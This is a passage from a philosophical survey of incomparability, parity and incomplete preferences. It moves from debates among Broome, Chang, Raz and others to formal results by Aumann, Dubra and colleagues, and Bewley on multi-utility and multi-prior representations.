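So if there are real gaps, their edges must be perfectly sharp, and at some salary one more dollar changes the legal career from unranked to better than the musical one. Broome and Elson both find this incredible, and conclude that there are only borderline cases, not real gaps. The principle does not apply in the middle of a range of borderline cases, because there it is neither false that law is better nor false that music is better.

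Most of the criticism concerns the collapsing principle. In *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), Erik Carlson called it dubious. In one of his counterexamples, Alf is slightly better than Beth at rhetoric, and they are equally good philosophers in all other respects. Our concept of a good philosopher may leave it indeterminate whether rhetoric counts. If so, Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth, but the principle implies that he is definitely better. Broome replied that the example assumes a skill can be indeterminately relevant, which anyone who accepts the principle denies. Carlson responded to Broome's doubts in *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013), while Cristian Constantinescu proposed restricting the principle to cases without indeterminate relevance.

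Elson devised a case that neither defence covers. One set of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A contains ten tall men, set B contains ten tall men and one borderline-tall man, and set C contains eleven tall men. A is definitely not settaller than B, and it is not false that B is settaller than A. By the collapsing principle, B is settaller than A, which requires the eleventh man in B to be tall. But B is definitely not settaller than C, and it is not false that C is settaller than B. By the principle again, C is settaller than B, which requires the same man not to be tall. Broome cannot reply that borderline-tall men are impossible, because his view that incommensurability is vagueness requires borderline cases. Elson argues that restricting the principle won't work either, since such sets can be built around nearly any borderline case of any word.

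Even writers who share Broome's conclusion reject his collapsing principle. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, imagine sculptors soldering a bronze crown on to a statue, at a moment when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. Two applications of the principle imply that the statue is heavier than the old bronze alone and lighter than the old and new bronze together, so only part of the crown would belong to the statue. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, defends the principle against Elson's charge that it leads to contradictions if there are borderline cases, but still finds it implausible. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version to escape the common type of counterexample. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, gives a formal model of value relations that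 contains both vagueness and incommensurability, which casts doubt on Broome's claim that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability.

Broome's argument is therefore not a good reason to think that gaps are impossible, though incommensurability may still be vagueness. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, defends that view without the collapsing principle, because it can explain most of what is puzzling about incommensurable options. Everyone already accepts that words have borderline cases, so if those cases explain our hesitation over careers, we have less need to posit a further phenomenon. The vagueness view is therefore simpler, but that matters little if Chang is right that hard comparisons and borderline baldness call for different responses.

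### Whether "better" leaves room for gaps

Dorr and colleagues argue from the way people use comparative words that rankings are complete. Their principle, Comparability, covers every comparative, from "healthier" to "more beautiful". If two things are each at least as F as themselves, then at least one of them is at least as F as the other. The condition excludes cases such as whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two, since a number isn't even as tall as itself.

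Their simplest evidence against incomparability is that people automatically infer from "Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better. If the two papers were incomparable, the first claim would be true and the second false, so the inference would be invalid. But it seems valid for any comparative, including ones with many dimensions and ones formed from made-up words.

A believer in gaps might reply that "as good as" takes for granted that the two papers are comparable, as "Taylor has stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. Dorr and colleagues test this by putting the phrase inside a conditional, where such assumptions survive. "If Taylor stops smoking, she will save money" still implies that she smokes. But a teacher can say that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will get only an A minus for the course, and nobody will object that the papers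 may not be comparable. The evidence is less clear when the negation is more explicit, since "it is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's" less obviously implies that Kyle's is better. Dorr and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people hear the longer phrase as a refusal to endorse the comparison.

Their other argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which says that if one thing is F and another is not, the first is more F than the second. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. Now imagine a ladder of careers as a clarinettist, each paying $10 more than the one below. If Raz's example is a case of incomparability, then for any two neighbouring careers on the ladder we should be able to find some legal career unranked against both, since the difficulty of weighing law against music does not disappear at particular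 salaries. But some careers on the ladder are good and others are not, so somewhere a good career is directly above one that isn't good. Take the legal career that is supposed to be unranked against these two. If it is good, it is better than the lower one, and if it is not good, the upper one is better than it, so either way it is ranked against one of them.

Someone who answers that gaps never occur across the boundary between good careers and others would have to say the same about the boundaries for "very good" and "extremely good", and about any others we might draw, because the same inference works there. Flanigan and Halstead use a similar principle to argue that options must be comparable if epistemicism about vagueness is correct.

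The other reply is to give up Strong Monotonicity. Gustafsson has rejected it for "good" because, together with some further assumptions about value, it excludes incomparability. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) also defends incomparability against arguments that use the principle. A defender of incomparability can say that the principle holds in the cases people normally consider, where the healthy person is much healthier than the unhealthy one, and fails only when two incomparable people fall on opposite sides of the boundary between healthy and unhealthy. Dorr and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the inference feels valid. Most food is not pecan pie, but nobody thinks that "this is food" implies "this is not a pecan pie". In their view, philosophers have mistaken borderline cases of vague words for incomparability.

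Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's evidence in *Consequences of comparability* concerns English comparatives, and "weakly prefers" in decision theory need not be one. They allow that people can introduce new expressions of the form "more F than" that break their principles, but they set such uses aside. A theorist could define weak preference as, for example, a settled disposition to choose one option and not regret it, and that relation may hold in neither direction. The linguistic argument may show that no two careers are incomparable in goodness, but we would need a further argument to show that a rational person must have this disposition towards one of them.

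### What an agent should do about its hesitation

The two rival explanations are also less convincing for preference than for value. A person may not know what she wants, or it may be indeterminate whether she prefers a career in law to one in music. If it is indeterminate in the way that supervaluationists describe, she still satisfies completeness, since on every sharpening she prefers one career or is indifferent. If she satisfies the other axioms too, it is true that she maximizes the expected value of some utility function, though this isn't true of any particular function. But sometimes it is plainly false that she prefers either career or is indifferent, because she has formed no such attitude. A hidden or vague ranking of the careers by value wouldn't change that, and it would give her a reason to form a preference only if rational preferences have to follow value.

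If she hesitates because she doesn't know which career is better, she should look for information as long as it is worth the time and money. She can talk to lawyers or spend a summer in an orchestra. If she can't learn any more, she can assign probabilities to the possible break-even salaries, at which the legal career would be exactly as good as the musical one. Suppose she thinks the break-even salary is equally likely to be $60,000 or $90,000, and that each extra dollar makes the legal career better by the same amount. The two careers then have equal expected value at $75,000, so if she goes by expected value she should prefer music below that salary and law above it. If her probabilities are exact, she therefore has a complete ranking despite her uncertainty, and a small sweetener breaks any tie. If she still hesitates over a wide range of salaries, she either hasn't finished her calculations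 or has no exact probabilities to use in them.

If "better than" is vague and she knows the relevant facts about both lives, there is nothing left to find out. She may adopt a sharpening, but choosing case by case can lead her into a mistake. Suppose she takes law at $70,000 over music on Monday, then takes music over law at $71,000 when the choice is open again on Tuesday. Monday's choice was no mistake only if the break-even salary is $70,000 or less, and Tuesday's only if it is $71,000 or more. On every sharpening, then, she took the worse career at least once, so it is true that she went wrong but indeterminate when. If there is a hidden ranking, she also went wrong at least once, and there is a fact about when, even if she never learns it. If there is a real gap between music and both versions of the legal career, she did not take a worse career over a better one on either day.

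## Parity as a fourth way of comparing

Someone who rejects both ignorance and vagueness as explanations will say that neither of Raz's two careers is better and that they are not equally good. Raz concludes that they are incomparable. Chang thinks this does not follow, because the careers may instead be on a par, the fourth relation she adds to better, worse and equally good.

Chang rejects what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, the assumption that if two items are comparable, then one is better or they are equally good. Raz needs this assumption to conclude that two items are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. People who believe in a hidden or vague ranking need it too, since they consider only these three relations.

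### Whether parity is true only by definition

One might object that "incomparable" just means that neither item is better and they are not equally good, so Chang could defend parity only by giving the word a new meaning. Chang replies by imagining a dichotomist, who holds that two items are incomparable whenever neither is better, and who must therefore call two identical cups of tea incomparable. If he were only announcing how he uses a word, he could not be mistaken, but he seems to be, because he has forgotten that things can be equally good. To recognise his mistake, we need an idea of comparability that does not come with a fixed list of relations. Chang's idea is that two items are comparable if some positive relation holds between them. This leaves open how many positive relations there are, so the trichotomist, who accepts only "better", "worse" and "equally good", may have forgotten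 one as well.

This reply shows that the dispute is about more than words, but not that a fourth relation exists. We can correct the dichotomist because we already understand "equally good" and can point to clear cases of it. Parity is less familiar, so Chang also has to argue that some positive relation holds where the other three do not, and explain what it is.

### The chaining argument

Chang argues for parity by elimination, in three stages. She first uses the small-improvement argument to show that for some pairs none of the three familiar relations holds. She then argues, through the chaining argument, that some of these pairs are still comparable, and here she disagrees with Raz. Finally, she uses the examples of Herbert's thinning hair and Jack's two piles to argue that these pairs are not borderline cases of a vague word.

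1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
2. A series of possible sculptors leads from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect of creativity and the same in every other.
3. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative.
4. Between two very different items, a small change in a single respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability.
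5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo.
6. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth one does.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She finds it hard to believe that slightly changing a career in one respect could make it incomparable with another career if the two were comparable before. But she accepts that the principle has limits. Raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600 in small steps may at some point introduce a new value, such as membership of the upper class, and the careers may then no longer be comparable.

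The principle also fails where a rule decides what is comparable. Suppose nobody can weigh your well-being against mine, so one state of affairs is better than another only if it is better for one of us and worse for neither. If you have 10 units and I have 9 in the first state, and you have 9 and I have 10 in the second, the states are incomparable. Giving you one more unit in the second state makes it better than the first. Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where we can balance the relevant respects against each other. She thinks the chaining argument yields parity in those cases, and that there may be real incomparability where no balancing is possible.

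Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects that the chain can pass from cases that need no balancing to cases that do. One of his careers scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, and the other scores 5 and 10. The chain starts from a career that scores 1 and 5, worse than the second career in both respects, and raises its salary score. Once that score passes 5, the career is better than the second for salary but still worse for environment. We then have to weigh salary against environment, which Raz says we cannot do.

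Chang could start higher up, with a career that scores 6 and 5. Its salary is slightly better than the second career's and its working environment much worse, so it may seem clearly worse overall. Boot replies that if the extra salary is negligible, we can ignore it and compare the careers without a trade-off. If it is not negligible, calling the career worse assumes that the trade-off is possible. Even if some trade-offs are possible, Raz can hold that a great success of one kind is better than a modest success of another, while two modest successes of different kinds are incomparable.

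Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares step 4 with the claim that one more pound cannot make a poor man rich. Suppose some sculptors are incomparable with Mozart, and the lower edge of this zone is vague. No particular improvement would then clearly carry a sculptor into the zone, so step 4 would seem true at every point on the chain, even though Michelangelo was well inside the zone. Chang relies on her third stage to answer this worry, but that stage shows at most that Michelangelo himself is not a borderline case. Sculptors further down the chain may still be borderline cases of being comparable with Mozart. She also suggests that "comparable" is not vague, because things cannot be more or less comparable, though she doubts that this is decisive.

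If the zone instead has a sharp edge, one small improvement does make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. Step 4 rules this out, so anyone who accepts step 4 has already rejected the zone and does not need the chain. Elson claims only that no argument of this kind can establish parity, not that parity is false. Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016) similarly objects that the principle may beg the question, and adds that it leaves very little room for incomparability, because almost any two items in a hard case are joined by some chain to a pair as lopsided as Mozart and Talentlessi.

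Chang's own view also makes step 4 harder to accept. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi but not more creative than Michelangelo, so he stops being more creative somewhere on the chain between them, whether at a sharp point or a blurred one. If small improvements can end that relation, it is unclear why they cannot also end comparability. Chang can answer that parity replaces "more creative", whereas incomparability would leave no positive relation. This will convince only people who already think that losing every positive relation is too large a change for small improvements to produce. The chaining argument explains why one might believe in parity, but it gives Raz little reason to change his mind.

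### A difference that favours neither side

In her later paper *Hard Choices*, Chang describes parity directly. She asks what the evaluative difference between two items is, whether it favours one of them, and whether its size is zero.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one item? | Is its size greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | yes | yes |
| Equally good | no | no |
| On a par | no | yes |

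Incomparable items have no evaluative difference at all, not even a difference of zero. Chang's example of parity is a bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie. The sorbet is tart and refreshing, the pie is sweet and comforting, and they are about as tasty as each other. A thimbleful of sorbet would be less pleasurable than a generous slice of pie, so the two can be compared. With ordinary portions, neither is tastier, but the difference in taste between them is greater than zero, which is the difference between the sorbet and itself. Her rough test is that two items are on a par if they are very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood overall, as two essays that both deserve a B may be.

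Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, criticises an earlier version of this idea, in which Chang compared parity to the distance between two cities. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, and this distance favours neither. Carlson points out that distance is a relation between two cities, whereas value is something one item can have more of than another. If we compare a property that each city has, such as how far north it is, the difference favours one of them. Chang might reply that items on a par differ in the quality of their value, not its quantity. But Carlson thinks that if quantities of value cannot be compared across qualities, the relation between the items looks more like incomparability than parity. The sorbet and the pie make the idea easier to imagine, but they do not remove this difficulty, because Raz could describe them in the same way and call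 them incomparable.

### Models of parity

Expected utility theory gives each option a single number, but the philosopher Joshua Gert proposed giving it an interval, which represents the range of strengths with which a person may rationally prefer it. One option is better than another if its whole interval lies above the other's. If the intervals overlap, neither option is better and they are not equally good.

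*Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) gives two short proofs that this rule fails. First, the rule implies that an item is not as good as itself, because its interval overlaps with itself. Second, suppose that A has the interval from 3 to 8 and B the interval from 4 to 6, so that neither is better. Anything better than A must have an interval wholly above 8, and therefore wholly above B's. Any improvement to A, however small, would then make it better than B, so Gert's model excludes the cases it was meant to describe.

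She proves that, under some plausible assumptions, only one rule for intervals avoids these problems. Under this rule, items with identical intervals are equally good. A is better than B if their intervals differ and neither end of A's is lower than the same end of B's. Two items are on a par only if one interval extends beyond the other at both ends, as the interval from 3 to 8 does with the interval from 4 to 6.

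Chang thinks that even this rule is too restrictive. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste. A mixture of any two might taste better than either alone but not better than the third. On the interval rule, the three plain juices must have intervals nested inside one another, for example from 0 to 10, from 2 to 8 and from 4 to 6. Anything better than the first and the third must have an interval that starts at 4 or higher and ends at 10 or higher, so it is also better than the second. The mixture of the first and third juices must therefore taste better than all three plain juices, which contradicts the example. Chang concludes that no reasonable model using intervals can represent parity.

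Rabinowicz analyses value using the set of permissible preference orderings instead of an interval. One item is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two items are equally good if every permissible ordering is indifferent between them. Two items are on a par if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. They are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves them unranked.

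This model can represent the three juices with three permissible orderings. In each, a different plain juice ranks above the mixture of the other two, and every mixture ranks above its ingredients. The apple and orange mixture is then better than apple or orange alone, because it ranks above both in all three orderings. It is on a par with pineapple, because pineapple ranks higher in one ordering and the mixture ranks higher in the other two.

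For any pair, a permissible ordering can contain a preference for the first item, a preference for the second, indifference or a gap. Rabinowicz allows any combination of these four to be permissible, as long as at least one is, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible value relations. Four of the fifteen count as parity, since they permit a preference in each direction and may or may not permit indifference and gaps. Some others have no ordinary name, such as the relation where it is permissible to prefer the first item or to be indifferent, but not to prefer the second. Chang says in *Hard Choices* that she is sympathetic to this approach and to Gert's, but notes that both assume we should explain value in terms of fitting attitudes. Someone who thinks we should prefer things because they are better may find this the wrong way round.

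Carlson avoids the assumption by defining parity in terms of "better than" alone. He first calls one item "almost better" than another if it is not better, but either everything better than the first is also better than the second, or everything worse than the second is also worse than the first. Two items are on a par if neither is better than the other and a third item meets one of two conditions. Either the third item is better than one of them and almost better than the other, or one of them is better than the third item and the other is almost better than it.

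Suppose the only options are one musical career and a series of legal careers whose salaries rise in steps of $1,000. Law is worse than music if it pays less than $60,000, unranked against music from $60,000 to $89,000, and better from $90,000. Law at $89,000 is almost better than music, because every legal career that pays more is better than music. Law at $89,000 is also better than law at $70,000, so law at $70,000 is on a par with music.

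In Chang's example of your well-being and mine, the definition gives incomparability if well-being has no upper or lower limit. Whatever we add to your share, a state that leaves me with only 9 units never comes close to being better than one that gives me 10. Carlson's definition therefore precisely separates pairs that a series of improvements can bring close to being ranked from pairs that it cannot. But he uses the chaining argument to show that pairs of the first kind are comparable, and he does not claim that any cases of parity exist. Raz could accept this distinction and say that it separates two kinds of incomparability.

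### Parity and justified choice

Parfit's "rough equality", which he later called imprecise equality, is easy to confuse with parity. On Chang's reading, Parfit has rough versions of all three familiar relations, so one item can be roughly better than, roughly worse than or roughly equal to another. Parfit thinks comparisons of value are often imprecise because no exact unit measures the difference. Chang thinks parity is a different relation from equality, and that the difference is not due to imprecision.

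These views also lead to different advice about choice. Chang reports that Parfit would treat imprecisely equal options as we should treat incomparable ones. James Griffin, who also believes in rough equality, would treat roughly equal options as if they were equally good, so tossing a coin is appropriate. Raz thinks either choice between incomparable options, such as law and music, can be rational.

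Chang denies that choice between incomparable options can be rational. In *Hard Choices* she discusses Raz's example of a choice between a pear and a banana that are incomparable. Raz holds that wanting the pear is not a reason that bears on the comparison, but that it can make choosing the pear rational. Chang replies that if the desire is relevant, it should already have counted in the comparison, and if it is not, bringing it in changes the choice. She thinks someone facing incomparable options can only "plump" for one, as Sartre's pupil must if no values exist before he chooses. When options are equally good, the chooser has at least concluded through reason that they are equal, so taking either is an exercise of reason.

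Boot compares choices between options on a par with choices between incomparable options, and sees no ground for calling one rational and not the other. In either case, a person choosing between two careers may know that one has the better salary, that the other has the better working environment, and that neither is worse overall. She may choose either, but has no reason that settles which. Chang had suggested that parity has a distinctive role, because people choosing between items on a par must fit their choices to their earlier ones to avoid ending up with something worse. Boot notes that the same is true of incomparable options.

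Chang's more ambitious answer is that a person can create a reason by committing herself. In *Hard Choices* she distinguishes given reasons, whose source lies outside the will, from will-based reasons. When the given reasons for law and philosophy are on a par, someone choosing between them can commit to the financial security of law. That security then gives her a new reason, and she may now have most reason to become a lawyer. Another person with the same options might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and have most reason to become a philosopher, though neither career was better before they committed.

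Unlike a promise, such a commitment does not need anyone else's acceptance, and it does not bind the person, who can undo it the next moment if she can no longer stand behind what she chose. She also does not have to commit. She may "drift" into law because it will please her parents, without putting her will behind that or any other feature of the career, and Chang accepts that drifting is also rational. Given reasons limit the will's power to create reasons. Without that limit, a person could give herself a reason to commit murder, and Chang thinks that some views derived from Kant cannot easily rule this out.

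Boot thinks this is just what Raz calls the will. But for Raz, the will settles a choice that reasons leave open, while for Chang it adds a reason, so the committed lawyer can give a reason for choosing law over philosophy that the drifter cannot. It is not obvious why standing behind the security of law could create a reason when the careers are on a par but not when they are incomparable in Raz's sense. Chang answers that practical reason does not apply to incomparable options at all, a claim Boot and Raz reject.

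### Whether an ordering needs a fourth relation

An agent that holds two options on a par does not weakly prefer either to the other. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, as they would be if it found the options incomparable. Counting parity as weak preference would restore completeness but violate transitivity. Suppose the agent prefers pie with cream to plain pie but holds each on a par with sorbet. It would then weakly prefer plain pie to sorbet and sorbet to pie with cream, but not plain pie to pie with cream. Neither way of treating parity satisfies both axioms, so an agent that holds options on a par does not meet the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

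Chang nevertheless thinks a partial ordering "underdescribes" the attitudes a rational agent can have. It shows that the agent ranks neither option above the other, but not whether she has compared them and found them on a par. Gustafsson infers that preference needs a fourth relation too, because he thinks every value relation has a matching preference relation. If the arguments for parity in value succeed, he thinks, parallel arguments show that a person can hold two options on a par in her preferences. Chang's proposal to design AI systems that recognise parity also requires a system to distinguish parity from a mere gap in its ranking.

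Rabinowicz explains parity without a fourth relation. In his model, a person prefers one of two options, is indifferent between them or leaves them unranked, and parity depends on which of these attitudes are permissible. Careers in law and music are on a par if one person may prefer law and another music without either being mistaken. If he is right, parity does not show that rational preferences may be incomplete. Every permissible ordering might be complete, with some ranking law above music and others ranking music above law, and the two careers would still be on a par. To show that a rational agent may leave them unranked, one would also have to show that some permissible orderings contain gaps.

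## Representing incomplete preferences with sets of utilities and probabilities

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not cover a person with gaps in her preferences, but if she meets its other axioms, a set of utility functions can represent her preferences. She weakly prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set ranks it at least as high, and she has a preferential gap when some functions rank the first option higher and others rank the second higher.

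Suppose a graduate scores careers out of ten for salary and for how interesting the work is. A legal career, A, scores 7 for salary and 3 for interest, while a musical career, B, scores 3 and 7. She thinks salary deserves between a quarter and three quarters of the weight, but she has no more exact view. The utility function u₁ gives salary three quarters of the weight, and u₂ gives it one quarter. For A, u₁ is ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 3 = 6, and u₂ is ¼ × 7 + ¾ × 3 = 4. The table adds A+, a legal career one point better on each score, and A++, a much better legal career.

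| Career | Salary | Interest | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| A++ | 10 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The functions disagree about A and B, so she leaves them unranked. Both rank A+ above A, so she prefers A+ to A, but u₂ still ranks B above A+, so A+ and B are unranked too. Both rank A++ above B, so she prefers A++ to B even though the work is slightly less interesting. She needs no further functions for the weights in between, because if u₁ and u₂ rank two careers the same way, so does every weighting between them.

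The graduate therefore satisfies the first three steps of the small-improvement argument, and her preferences are transitive, because if every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z. Independence and continuity also hold if she compares lotteries by their expected value on each function. So a person can give up completeness without giving up any other axiom of the theorem. Her gaps need not make her preferences incoherent in other ways, though this does not show that the gaps themselves are rational.

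### Aumann's single utility

When Aumann dropped completeness in 1962, he asked how much a single utility function could still do. He kept transitivity and independence, along with a weak form of continuity, and proved that there is a function *u* such that, if the agent strictly prefers lottery X to lottery Y, then

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) > Σ p_Y(o) · u(o).

If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, their expected utilities are equal. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a higher expected utility also implies a preference, but in Aumann's theorem the agent may not prefer the option with the higher expected utility.

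The sum of the graduate's two functions is a utility of Aumann's kind. It gives 10 to A, 12 to A+, 10 to B and 16 to A++, which respects all her strict preferences. But it also ranks A equal to B and A+ above B, and she holds neither view. An observer who knew only the sums could not tell which rankings were hers.

Other functions fit her preferences equally well. For example, u₁ + 4u₂ gives 22 to A, 27 to A+, 28 to B and 37 to A++, so it ranks B above A+. The plain sum has no special status, because the unit of each function is arbitrary. If she multiplied u₂ by four, her preferences would stay the same, but the plain sum would then rank B above A+. The tie between A and B at 10 therefore depends on the units chosen. Using u₁ alone would not work, because it would rank A equal to a career worth 6 on u₁ and 5 on u₂, which she strictly prefers to A.

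She can still use a function of this kind to guide her choices. If she always takes the career with the highest sum, she never takes one when she strictly prefers another on offer. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore behave like an expected-utility maximizer, though the theorem does not require it to.

In a 1964 note, Aumann reported that Theorem B of his paper, a separate result from the existence of *u*, was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as u₁ and u₂ do for the graduate, or if a stronger continuity axiom replaces the original one. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction, and a one-page corrigendum followed in 2019.

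The strength of the continuity axiom also affects whether a set of utilities can describe an agent's preferences. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas 2021) compares two versions. Suppose an agent prefers every mixture of X and Y to Z, however small the share of X. Aumann's version requires only that the agent not prefer Z to Y, while the stronger version, which Aumann thought too strong for his purposes, requires the agent to weakly prefer Y to Z.

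Suppose a more demanding graduate prefers one career to another only if it is strictly higher on both functions. Let Y be a career worth 6 and 5, which ties with A on u₁ and beats it on u₂. Mixing Y with any chance of A++ gives a lottery strictly higher than A on both functions, so she prefers every such lottery to A. But she does not weakly prefer Y itself to A, so her preferences satisfy Aumann's version and violate the stronger one. The sum u₁ + u₂ still respects her preferences, but no set of utilities represents them exactly, because preferences represented that way must satisfy the stronger version.

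### A set of utilities that records the gaps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already imagined giving each option a list of numbers, as McCarthy and colleagues note, but did not develop the idea. The best-known theorem of this kind is by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They assume that weak preference is transitive, that everything is at least as good as itself, and that independence and continuity hold. Continuity here means that if the agent weakly prefers each lottery in one series to its partner in another, and both series approach a limit, the agent weakly prefers the first limit to the second. There is then a set U of utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if

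Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o) for every u in U.

This representation works in both directions, so it shows which options are unranked as well as which are preferred. If U contains just one function, the representation theorem reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The result requires the possible prizes to form a compact metric space, which they do if there are finitely many of them or if they are sums of money between two fixed limits.

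Independence is the reason a set of utility functions is enough to represent incomplete preferences. It implies that a preference between two lotteries depends only on how their probabilities differ, so each comparison amounts to a shift of probability from some outcomes to others. For the graduate, moving probability from B to A++ is a favourable shift. If a shift is favourable, so is one half as large, and two favourable shifts combine into a third, so the favourable shifts form a convex cone. If her preferences were complete, every shift or its reverse would be favourable, so the cone would fill half of the space, and its flat boundary would fix a single utility function. If she leaves some options unranked, the cone is narrower. A closed convex cone is the intersection of a set of half-spaces, each of which corresponds to one utility function.

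The same picture shows how far the set of utilities is unique, a result that Dubra and colleagues also establish. The preferences fix the cone, but different collections of half-spaces can intersect in the same cone. The graduate's preferences would stay the same if she multiplied either function by a positive number, added a constant to it, or included the sum u₁ + u₂ as a third member of the set. She could not remove u₂, because A would then beat B. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed collection of functions by multiplying functions by positive numbers, adding constants, adding functions to one another, and taking limits.

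Representing an agent's preferences with exactly two utility functions therefore does not show that the agent has two separate goals. The graduate's preferences do determine u₁ and u₂, up to their zero points and units, because these are the extremes of her set and every other function in it lies between them.

Later work has looked for the limits of the theorem. McCarthy and colleagues proved that with infinitely many outcomes, if the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions, some preferences satisfy independence and the stronger of their two continuity axioms but cannot be represented by a set of utilities. If the number of dimensions is countable, the two axioms suffice, so this problem does not arise for an agent with finitely many possible outcomes. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends the approach to lotteries over arbitrary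 outcomes, and also gives a representation for preferences that satisfy independence but may be neither transitive nor continuous.

### A set of probabilities

The graduate is undecided about how much salary matters. A person can also know exactly what she wants but be undecided about how likely she is to get it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. The distinction makes little difference in standard decision theory, because an agent who lacks a known probability supplies its own and uses it to maximize expected utility.

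Truman Bewley thought the standard theory had an odd consequence. If two people with the same aims and information make different decisions, the theory often implies that they assign different probabilities and so should be willing to bet with each other. People often disagree about decisions, but they seldom bet on them outside casinos and race tracks. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), which circulated from 1986, explains the lack of betting by dropping completeness. Its theorem replaces the agent's single probability distribution with a closed convex set of distributions. The agent prefers one act to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. All the distributions agree about events with known probabilities, so preferences are incomplete only where probabilities are unknown.

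Suppose an investor thinks the probability p of some event lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and cannot narrow it down. She can accept or refuse a bet that gains her 13 units of utility if the event occurs and loses her 10 if it does not. The bet's expected value is 13p − 10(1 − p) = 23p − 10. This is linear in p, so she only has to check p = 0.4 and p = 0.6.

| Bet on the event | Value if p = 0.4 | Value if p = 0.6 | Compared with refusing |
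|---|---|---|---|
| Win 10 or lose 10 | −2 | 2 | unranked |
| Win 13 or lose 10 | −0.8 | 3.8 | unranked |
| Win 16 or lose 10 | 0.4 | 5.6 | preferred |

Raising the prize from 10 to 13 is a sweetening, since it makes the bet better whatever p is. But she ranks neither bet against refusing. If the event were a fair coin toss, she would be indifferent between refusing and taking the bet with a prize of 10, and she would accept the bet at any larger prize. With the unknown event, she requires a prize above 15.

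At a prize of exactly 15, the bet has an expected value of zero if p is 0.4 and a positive expected value if p is higher. Bewley takes strict preference as basic and requires the preferred option to have a strictly higher expected value at every probability in the set, so his investor does not prefer this bet to refusing. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) starts from weak preference, as Dubra and colleagues do, and in that version the investor does prefer the bet. The two versions differ only in boundary cases like this one.

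The ends of the range are the investor's buying and selling prices. She would buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens for anything less than 0.4 and sell one for anything more than 0.6, but between those prices she does not prefer to trade. An expected-utility maximizer buys below a single price and sells above it. Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017), in *Incomplete Variational Preferences*, generalize this to a condition that does not depend on independence. An agent's preferences are complete if and only if, for every pair of acts, the payment that makes one act at least as good as the other is the same payment that makes it no better. For the bet at 13 to 10, the investor prefers any sure gain above 3.8 to the bet, prefers the bet to any sure loss greater than 0.8, and does not rank the bet against the sums in between.

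Bewley's theory also explains why people who disagree may not bet. Suppose a second investor thinks the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The first will pay at most 0.4 for the ticket, but the second will not sell it below 0.7. The second will pay at most 0.5, but the first wants at least 0.6. If the second investor's range began at 0.65, they could trade at any price between 0.6 and 0.65. Bewley suggested that the same reluctance may explain why many markets for insurance and forward contracts do not exist.

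### Inertia

The investor's preferences do not determine whether she takes the bet at 13 to 10. Bewley requires her to choose an undominated plan, meaning that no other available plan has a higher expected value on every probability in her set. Accepting and refusing are both undominated. He therefore adds an assumption, inertia, under which a person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers. If the investor starts with no bet, she refuses. If she already holds the bet, she keeps it, because refusing is not better on every probability either. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a patient who would likewise stay with a familiar treatment when offered a new one.

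Inertia can cost the investor money. Suppose she refuses the bet at 13 to 10 on the event, and somebody then offers her a bet at 13 to 10 against it. This second bet is worth 13(1 − p) − 10p = 13 − 23p, which is 3.8 if p is 0.4 and −0.8 if p is 0.6, so she refuses it too. If she had taken both bets, she would have won one and lost the other, for a certain gain of 3.

The investor refused the bet on the event because p might be as low as 0.4, and the bet against it because p might be as high as 0.6. But no single value of p makes both bets bad, since their expected values always add up to 3. An expected-utility maximizer has a single value for p, so it would accept at least one of them. The investor would accept both bets as a package, since a gain of 3 beats refusing at every probability. She misses that gain only when she has to consider the bets separately.

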